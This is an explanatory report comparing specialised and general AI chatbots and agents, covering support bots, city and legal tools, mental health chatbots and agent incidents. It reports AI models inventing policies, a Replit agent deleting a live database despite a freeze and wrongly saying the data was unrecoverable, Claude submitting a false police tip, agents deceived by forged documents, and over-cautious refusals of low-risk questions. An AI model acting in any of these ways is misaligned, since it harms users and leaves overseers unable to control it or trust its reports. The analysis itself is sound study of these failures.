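In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that no such policy existed and that Sam was an AI bot. According to the technology site dev.ua, the customer didn't know that Sam wasn't human.

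The customer posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News. Others took the reply as official, and several announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. A Cursor representative corrected the false policy on Reddit three hours later. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the customer and traced the logouts to a fault on slow connections. Cursor began labeling AI replies but kept using AI as the first filter for support email.

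The bot had told several customers about the policy, and Cursor seems to have learned of this only from the forums. News spread fast because the supposed rule affected something many programmers do every day, and programmers talk to each other online. If the bot had invented a reason for refusing one person's refund, that customer might have accepted it, as most users did in Potts and Sudhof's study of open-ended chat.

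This failure is closer to misalignment than misreading a document would be. The bot apparently had no source for the policy, and saying it didn't know the cause would have taken no special ability. But people outside the company can't rule out a simpler cause without seeing the bot's instructions and the documents it had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* classifies the case as unintentional false or misleading information, which would fit either explanation.

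### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it. The bot told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It also said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances.

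The first article appeared more than five months after the launch. Shortly before it came out, the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, told a panel that the bot had "garnered trust". He mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." The site had a feedback option, and a city spokesperson said the bot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). The city did not say how many people had received wrong ones. An owner who followed the advice on tips might have discovered the error only when an employee complained.

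Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that the city kept the bot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The reporters also repeated a lawyer's question about withholding rent from a landlord who won't make repairs. The lawyer had got a plain "no", but the reporters got two very different answers to the same wording, so a single correct reply would have shown little about the bot's reliability.

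The wrong answers about tips and cash look like errors of fact. The ban on refusing cash dates from 2020, so the right answer was probably on the city's website, and the software either didn't find it or misread it. The reply about professional advice contradicted what the city wanted, but the city may have put the warning only on the web page and not in the bot's instructions.

Officials later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions that the bot would accept. By January 2026 the page told visitors to "ask an NYC government question only". Narrowing the scope this way could not have fixed the original problem, because a question about tips is about the city's rules and so is still within scope.

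A change of mayor ended the project. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read the coverage and suggested cutting the bot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first article. DPD, by contrast, had switched off its chatbot's AI component as soon as the bot swore at a customer. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that New York was continuing other uses of AI and expanding some of them.

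### Requests that involve several rules

A bot that has the right rules and can follow each one may still fail when a request involves more than one. Suppose a food company allows its chatbot to describe products but forbids personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose. A good reply gives the nutrition facts without a personal recommendation. Liu, Hu and colleagues at Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, studied such requests in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026).

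They first had people label 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of a firm they call Company M.

| Rules that applied to the request | Cases | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rule | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One rule | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several rules | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% |

Requests that involved several rules made up 47.6% of the cases but 79.3% of the errors. The bots answered 17.4% of requests wrongly, but Liu and colleagues use the audit only to motivate their benchmark, so that figure is not a firm estimate of Company M's failure rate. The audit is still useful because evidence from a deployer's own conversations is rare.

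The benchmark, COPAL, has 30 invented companies with 882 rules between them. Software breaks the rules down into when each one applies, which part of a reply it governs and what it requires. It then looks for rules that a single plausible request could bring into play together. There are four kinds of combination:

- The bot may answer one part of a request but not another.
- The bot must check something, such as the customer's identity, before it answers.
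- The bot may reveal some details of a record but must withhold others.
- The bot must pass the request to staff or another channel instead of carrying on.

Each test request comes with a set R of things that the reply must contain and a set F of things that it must avoid. If H is the set of things the reply does contain, the reply counts as an error when

R ⊄ H or F ∩ H ≠ ∅,

meaning that it leaves out something required or includes something forbidden. A bot can't pass by refusing everything, because refusing the legitimate part of a request also counts as an error.

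Nine models acted as the companies' chatbots and erred on 33.1% of 900 combined requests. Liu and colleagues also tested five of the models on versions of each request that involved only one of the rules. These five erred on 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule requests, but on 15.9% (GPT-5.5) to 49.3% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the combined ones.

A request with more rules offers more chances to fail, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The average error rate on single-rule requests was 2.98%, and a combined request involved about 2.6 rules. If each rule caused errors independently, the models would have failed on about

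1 − (1 − 0.0298)^2.6 ≈ 7.6%

of the combined requests. They failed on 31.1%. Long requests were hardly harder than short ones, and requests involving several rules that did not affect one another had an error rate of only 1.3%. The difficulty seems to come from rules that pull the reply in different directions. In one failure, a bot correctly answered a question about the status of a customer's baggage but also confirmed sensitive payment details.

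However, Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose this weakness, asking for ones in which each rule is easy alone but the combination "tempts the model to satisfy one policy and miss another". Two test models erred on 4.0% of the combined requests that a model wrote from the companies' rules without this guidance, compared with 31.9% with the full method. The 33.1% is therefore a rate for hard cases. The audit of Company M is better evidence that combined rules cause trouble in practice, although real requests that involve several rules may also be harder in other ways.

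The grading was lenient, if anything. In a sample of 200 replies, the automated judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people had found and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the correct replies. If it did the same throughout, the true error rate t satisfies

0.696t + 0.047(1 − t) = 0.331,

which gives about 44%. The ranking of the models is less certain, partly because GPT-5.5 also wrote the test requests.

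Liu and colleagues then tried the method on three chatbots that American cities offer to the public, asking each one 30 questions. Tampa's failed 13, Denver's 15 and Seabrook's 16, or 44 out of 90 in all. These figures don't measure how often the bots fail on ordinary questions, because residents rarely ask questions designed to make two rules conflict. The researchers also relied on published rules, so they could have marked a bot wrong for following an internal rule they didn't know about. The test does show that the weakness exists outside invented companies.

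COPAL's failures are the clearest alignment failures among these cases, because the rules were in the model's instructions and it usually followed each one when it applied alone. But ability probably matters too, since combining rules correctly takes skill and the best model made a third as many errors as the worst.

### Legal research tools against GPT-4

Legal research products cover a narrow domain and draw on large, excellent collections of cases, statutes and commentary. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly before the experiment. They put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which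 had to answer without documents. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or wrongly presented a source as supporting it.

An incomplete answer was either a refusal or an answer without proper citations. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
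| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a collection of articles by the company's own lawyers, had a low rate mainly because it answered less often. Magesh and colleagues found that when it and the Westlaw tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is close to a matched test of a narrow product and its underlying model. However, the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it answer questions that it would otherwise have declined.

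Many of the errors came from misreading legal sources. The Westlaw tool claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land but cited the case that had struck it down. Such mistakes are mostly failures of ability. Sycophancy does not seem to have been the main cause, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false assumption, which a sycophantic model would have accepted.

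LexisNexis released a new version after the test and explained that it had promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". By that standard, a link to a real case counts as a success even if the case contradicts the answer. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its main Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results, so the Westlaw figures come from a later round.

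These products and their general-purpose competitors have changed since 2024. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. All four AI products scored within four points of one another and above the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). The specialised tools kept some advantage in their sources. Alexi reported that it was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law.

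The test may overstate how well specialised tools perform, because vendors could choose whether to appear in it. The market leaders are absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A company with a good score would have had little reason to withhold it.

General models have not steadily improved at citations either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) warns that studies of legal AI measure different tasks and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. For example, *Commit or Abstain?* places the commercial tools' rates of 17% to 33% beside a rate of at least 58% for general models. The second figure comes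 from an earlier study with different questions, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of specialisation.

### Whether a specialist label makes people check less

A wrong answer does harm only if the user acts on it. If e is the share of answers that are wrong and c is the share of wrong answers that the user catches, the share that slips through is

e × (1 − c).

A specialised legal tool can make fewer errors than a general chatbot and still mislead lawyers more often if they trust it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time and a wary lawyer catches 80% of its errors. Then 6% of its answers mislead the lawyer. If the specialised tool is wrong only 15% of the time, but the lawyer trusts it and catches only half of its errors, 7.5% of its answers mislead the lawyer.

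No published experiment appears to measure this effect directly. A simple one would give lawyers identical answers, labeled as coming from either a legal database or a general chatbot, and record how often they opened the cited cases.

The existing evidence consists of individual cases, and they conflict. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a case before a US federal court in October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal claims and never checking them. But many people have been just as careless with general chatbots. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with public defenders, one participant had evidently kept checking the output of the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, and had learned to distrust them because they often cited cases that did not support their claims.

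Errors in specialised tools are also harder to catch. A judge can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but catching a wrong summary of a real case requires reading the decision and knowing whether a later court overruled it. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, and they suspect that the software was suppressing links to decisions marked as bad law. If so, lawyers had no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

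The public record also depends on which errors are noticed. A tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters that involve AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), written when the worldwide count was over 400, attributes most of the reported cases to consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. Specialised tools may invent fewer cases because they search a database of real ones. But consumer chatbots also have far more users, including people without a lawyer, and a citation to a nonexistent case is the easiest error for a court to discover, whereas a wrong summary of a real case could go unnoticed.

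## Mental health chatbots compared with general ones

A mental health chatbot has a narrow domain, but many of its users are in distress, so it is more likely to have dangerous conversations than a parcel bot or a legal research tool. Some of these products have handled such conversations better than general chatbots in tests, and others have handled them badly. Researchers came closest to a matched comparison when they gave the therapy chatbot Ash and three of OpenAI's general models the same questions.

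### Tessa's dieting advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association used to offer a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its lessons and replies in advance. In a trial with about 700 women, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, posted screenshots in which Tessa advised her to count calories and weigh herself every week. The association took the bot offline within days.

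Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI to it the year before. The association said Cass had not consulted it about the change. The trial had therefore tested a different product from the one that gave Maxwell dieting advice.

A general chatbot could give the same advice to most people without doing much harm, but that advice was dangerous for Tessa's users. Narrowing the audience had therefore raised the standard for a good in-domain answer.

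### Ash against three GPT-5 models

Slingshot AI, Ash's maker, trained the bot's language model on psychotherapy records with identifying details removed, then fine-tuned it on examples annotated by experts. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on four published test sets. The researchers ran every prompt or scripted conversation 100 times per model, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

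The models performed almost equally well on two of the test sets. One contained plainly unsafe requests, and every model replied safely at least 99.95% of the time. The other used scripted conversations that try to get round a refusal, for example by claiming an academic interest. Ash and the GPT-5 models gave safe replies in at least 98.9% of turns. GPT-5.2 did worst, with 12 unsafe replies in the suicide scenario against one for Ash. Each model had only 100 conversations, so those 12 replies could have come from as many as 12% of GPT-5.2's conversations.

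A third set of prompts, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced much larger differences. It covers three subjects with ten prompts each, and after the first reply the tester adds, "This is for a presentation." Each table cell gives the share of replies that were harmful, first for the original prompt and then for this follow-up.

| Subject | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
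|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 8.4% / 18% | 18% / 34% | 58% / 83% | 54% / 52% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.4% / 10% | 12% / 13% | 44% / 54% | 29% / 23% |
| Substance abuse | 9.9% / 8.8% | 31% / 45% | 54% / 69% | 45% / 43% |
| All three | 6.2% / 12.3% | 20.3% / 30.7% | 52.0% / 68.7% | 42.7% / 39.3% |

Ash did best in every row. The paper's abstract compares it with GPT-5.2, whose rate on eating disorders was 54.0% against Ash's 8.4%, but GPT-5's rate was only 18%. Overall, the general models differed from one another by up to 32 percentage points, more than twice the gap between Ash and GPT-5. The choice of general model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between GPT-5 and Ash.

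Ash's lead over GPT-5 on self-harm also nearly disappeared after the follow-up, a one-line excuse that takes no technical skill to write. Ash's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%.

The figures for GPT-5.2 need some caution because the paper's statistical tests for that model don't match the counts printed beside them. The test for eating disorders implies a harmful rate above 70%, rather than the reported 54%. Ash does much better than GPT-5.2 on either figure. A more general weakness is that each subject's 1,000 replies come from only ten prompts, so the results are much better evidence about those prompts than about other questions on the same subject.

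### How much of Ash's advantage is reluctance

The last test set has 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to methods. Clinicians had sorted them by how risky a direct answer would be. The table shows the share of replies that answered directly.

| Risk of the question | Number of questions | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 0.2% | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
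| High | 5 | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 10 | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| Low | 5 | 26.6% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Very low | 4 | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 30 | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |

Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never or almost never answered the riskiest questions directly. GPT-5.1 did so more often, almost entirely because of one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Ash had a real advantage on the high-risk questions, which it never answered directly.

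But it also rarely gave a direct answer to very-low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Ash's average is 43 points below GPT-5's. The nine questions rated low or very low risk account for 53% of that gap, and the eleven rated high or very high for only 13%.

The abstract nevertheless reports these averages as rates of "enabling or harmful content". It gives a range for suicide and self-harm of 0.4% to 11.27% for Ash and 29.0% to 54.4% for the general models. The upper end of each range is the share of responses that answered directly, so a correct national statistic counts as a failure.

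Ash was partly selective about which questions it answered directly. Two medium-risk questions asked for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, and Ash answered them directly 93% and 90% of the time, about as often as the GPT models. It never directly answered the other eight, most of which concerned methods or how to obtain them. An indirect reply is also not always a refusal. A therapist who hears a question about suicide statistics might well ask why the person wants to know, and the grader would probably have marked that response from Ash as "not direct".

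A general model can be just as reluctant. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, review an earlier study by McBain and colleagues that put the same 30 questions to three general chatbots from 2024. The odds that Google's Gemini would answer directly were 0.09 times ChatGPT's. By a cruder calculation, Ash's odds relative to GPT-5's were

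(0.113 / 0.887) / (0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.11.

Specialisation is therefore not necessary for this kind of caution.

More cautious chatbots are not always safer. One review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious. Another review, *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, describes safeguards that harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

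### What the comparison leaves open

Ash and the GPT-5 models differ in underlying model, training and purpose, so the study can't isolate the effect of narrowing. The GPT models also had no system prompt, except for one version of GPT-5 in one test. GPT-5 already passed that test every time without a system prompt. A company that built a therapy product on GPT-5 would at least give it instructions describing its job. The closest test of narrowing would compare GPT-5 with and without such instructions, or Ash's model with and without its specialist training.

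Stamatis and colleagues left out the system prompt to match typical use, but they accessed the general models through the developer interface, not the ChatGPT app. They also tested Ash without its extra safeguards, so neither Ash nor the general models had all the safeguards of a finished product.

GPT-4o alone graded these four tests, and the paper doesn't report checking its grades against human judgements. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper includes its grading instructions and most of its question-level results, even some that weaken its main claim. But an independent replication would be more useful than another test by the company.

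### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined how the finished product, Ash, handled suicide and self-harm in real use. Its conversational model can refer a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects risk in the user's messages. The classifier doesn't process the model's replies, so a mistake by one need not affect the other.

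The researchers drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model checked each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read the session, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
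|---|---|---|
| Flags needed, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Sessions flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either layer | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. One user typed only "SH" in the last message of a session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis number. In the third, Ash talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues describe these as edge cases, which seems fair for at least the first and third.

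The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator:

- 3 of all 20,000 sessions is 0.015%.
- 3 of the 800 flagged sessions is 0.38%, the paper's main figure.
- 3 of the 536 sessions that either the classifier caught or the psychologists confirmed is 0.56%.
- 3 of the 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier missed is 3.8%.

The denominator of the 0.38% includes 264 sessions in which the psychologists found no risk, which lowers the rate. The third figure is more informative, though nobody checked whether the classifier's 456 detections were all correct. The classifier missed 80 of the 536 sessions, or 15%, and the second layer, the conversational model, gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

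All these figures are lower bounds, because no psychologist read the 19,200 sessions that fell below the threshold for a flag. The audit could not detect a failure if both the language model and the classifier missed a veiled reference to suicide. The language model was also instructed not to flag some cases, such as urges that a user was resisting with coping strategies. December's clean result is less impressive because the threshold was stricter that month. If December resembled September, about 350 sessions with only one or two flags went unread.

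The researchers could narrow this gap by having psychologists read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. The sample would have to be large, because even if psychologists read 300 sessions and found no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or about 190 sessions.

In the audit, a session counted as handled if the user received crisis resources, whether or not the resources helped. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel finds the results reassuring but notes that there is little evidence that displaying a crisis line works. In the one study he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many did. The audit also didn't cover delusions, mania or false alarms.

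No one has published the same audit of a general chatbot, so we can't conclude from the 0.38% that Ash fails less often than ChatGPT. The audit does show how a narrow domain can bring a chatbot more high-risk conversations. About 2.7% of the sampled Ash sessions involved detected or confirmed risk, whereas OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sessions and weekly users are different units, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a therapy bot has to handle each crisis much better than a general chatbot to have the same failure rate across all its conversations.

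### Twenty-nine chatbots and one crisis script

In 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They based their messages on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the messages escalated from "I feel very depressed" to an imminent suicide attempt.

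None of the 29 chatbots responded adequately. The researchers rated 15 as marginal, meaning that the response fell short but probably didn't increase the risk, and 14 as inadequate (Scienceline, *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds*, 2026). When a tester wrote "I think I will do it", one bot praised the user's determination and asked for details of the plan. Only five of the 29 were general chatbots, so at least nine of the 24 mental health chatbots were rated inadequate.

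The standard was strict, and much of the failure involved the user's location. Of the 23 bots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, usually the United States, so an American user might have received a working number from the same bot. But a product made for people in distress and offered worldwide should find out where its user is. Even after the testers gave their location, only just over half of the apps provided the right number.

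Some mental health chatbots are also barely specialised. *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* (Heston, 2023) tested counselling agents that people had built on ChatGPT 3.5, mainly by adding instructions, and shared on a public website. *Barriers and Facilitators* reports that 88% of these agents shut down the conversation when suicidal statements escalated but resumed it when the user kept typing.

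Other therapy bots have had trouble with signs of distress short of a crisis. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, every bot recommended contacting someone after a user expressed passive suicidal thoughts. But none consistently recommended a professional when the user reported being too depressed to get out of bed or look after themselves.

### Companion bots against general assistants

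Companion chatbots are narrow only in that they offer a relationship; users can discuss anything with them. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with ten general assistants in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, but excluded bots made for mental health.

One researcher played a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

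| | Companion bots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Response rated appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm | 47% | 100% |

Companion bots got the top rating for empathy less often than general assistants, at 42% against 93%, even though they are sold for emotional connection. The study used a small sample and tested each bot only once in each situation, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The companies behind general assistants may have better models and larger safety teams, so the differences don't show that specialising in companionship causes bad responses.

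A count of incidents could reverse this ranking. The median companion bot had 1.8 million visits a month, and the median general assistant had 152 million. If the same share of visits to each involved a teenager in crisis, the general assistant would give about

(152 × 0.167) / (1.8 × 0.778) ≈ 18

times as many inappropriate responses, even though the companion bot's failure rate was almost five times as high. Companion bots probably receive a larger share of such conversations, which would reduce the ratio.

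### ChatGPT Health's crisis banner

OpenAI launched its consumer health feature, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues sent it 960 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each one needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). It recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 emergency cases, or 52%.

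That figure covers only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in the other 128 emergency cases, which involved four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, so the error rate across all 192 cases was 17%.

The test's format may also have caused some of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the product choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested general models on a similar asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely.

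The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, but they sent GPT-5.2 the original asthma prompts without test results. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions, while ChatGPT Health, which ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini, had done so in only one. The larger general model therefore did better than the specialised product on these prompts. The difference could come from the model's size, the product's settings or both. GPT-5.2's poor score on the reworded case also shows how sensitive such results are to phrasing.

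The findings on suicide are harder to attribute to the forced choice, because they concern a banner that the platform displays separately from the model's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues described seven patients with suicidal thoughts, wrote each description with and without medical test results, and sent each of the resulting 14 descriptions in 16 variants. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood test results. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

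Blood test results are irrelevant to whether someone needs a crisis line. The extra medical text may have made the software that triggers the banner less likely to classify the message as a personal crisis, but the study couldn't examine that software. If this explanation is right, the product's specialisation contributed to the failure, since people are more likely to paste laboratory results into a health tool than into an ordinary chat.

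Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI says the health version of ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also reports that in an earlier British study, general models also usually misjudged how urgently people needed care. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test ordinary ChatGPT, so their study can't show whether the health version was safer or more dangerous.

### Why some specialised products did better

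Ash's results are better than those of the other specialised products here, though no study tested them all together. Its maker designed the product to handle crises: it trained the model to respond to them, added a classifier that works independently and checked both against real conversations. Many of the products that did badly were specialised mainly by their label, instructions or character. Others had a safeguard that failed when users included ordinary details, such as a foreign location or a normal blood test.

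The case of Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot, suggests that good design isn't enough unless someone retests the product after each change. Tessa's original version had better clinical evidence behind it than most chatbots have today.

Elbarbary and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 11 studies. They argue that safe performance depends mainly on clinical intent in the design, not on the underlying technology. One of their examples is a crisis chatbot that was built on GPT-4, a general model, and followed an established method of crisis intervention. But its evaluation covered things such as ease of use and satisfaction, while the 29 commercial bots were given a crisis test. The review therefore supports clinical design as a plausible explanation, but it does not show that the GPT-4 bot would have passed the same test.

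General models have also improved without becoming narrow. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises, so Ash's lead over the GPT-5 models of 2025 may not extend to current models.

Scoping might help with the remaining weakness. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most models still helped too readily with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. A general assistant has to accept most writing tasks, so it must recognise the distress to know that it should decline. A therapy bot could decline to write any documents and ask the user what is going on.

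## Agents with a narrow task and wide access

A chatbot that only writes replies can do harm only through the people who read them. An agent can also act directly, for example by changing a database, sending an email or submitting a form. Its deployer therefore has two separate things to limit, which are the tasks the agent accepts (a subject limit) and what it can do while working on them (an access limit).

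Suppose a courier builds an agent only to correct misspelt addresses. The task could hardly be narrower, but if the agent logs in with an administrator's password, it can also delete every customer's record. Let A be the set of all actions the agent is able to take. The most damage it can do is

worst loss = the largest loss(a) for any a in A,

and the task appears nowhere in this expression. Security engineers try to shrink A until it contains only the actions that the task needs, a rule they call least privilege. Removing tools or narrowing permissions (what each tool may touch) doesn't help when the task itself needs a risky action. An agent that issues refunds has to be able to issue a wrong one, so the deployer may want a person to approve refunds first.

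### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for people who describe what they want in plain language. In July 2025 it deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Kumar and colleagues report that it did so during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to make any. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back.

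A subject limit would have made no difference, because managing the app's database was part of the agent's job. Lemkin had already told the agent to make no changes at all, but only in a written instruction. Its permissions still allowed it to change live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data, though developers have to take an extra step whenever they move a finished change to the live app. A planning mode protects more, but the agent can't build anything while in it.

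### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

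All of this was part of running a shop. A rule that the shop sell only snacks would have prevented the loss on the cubes, but not the discounts. A checkout system that rejected any price below cost would have prevented both, however persuasive the customers were. It would also have stopped Claudius from selling old stock below cost to clear it, unless a person approved the exception.

In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and better tools and opened shops in New York and London. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business mostly stopped losing money, but because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

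One addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which managed Claudius. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspected that the shop had made money despite its manager. Approval by another AI agent with similar weaknesses is evidently a poor substitute for approval by a person.

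People could also get around it by deceiving the agents. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists used forged board documents to convince the agents that the manager had lost its power to approve decisions, and goods became free again. A spending cap in the payment system would have applied even if both agents were deceived.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

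Claude models have also taken unwanted actions on other organisations' websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases from tests and the company's own work, not from customer products. Claude had a bounded job in each case described below.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

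Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for some purpose. If so, the model may have followed its instructions fairly closely, and the fault lay in an incomplete list of prohibitions.

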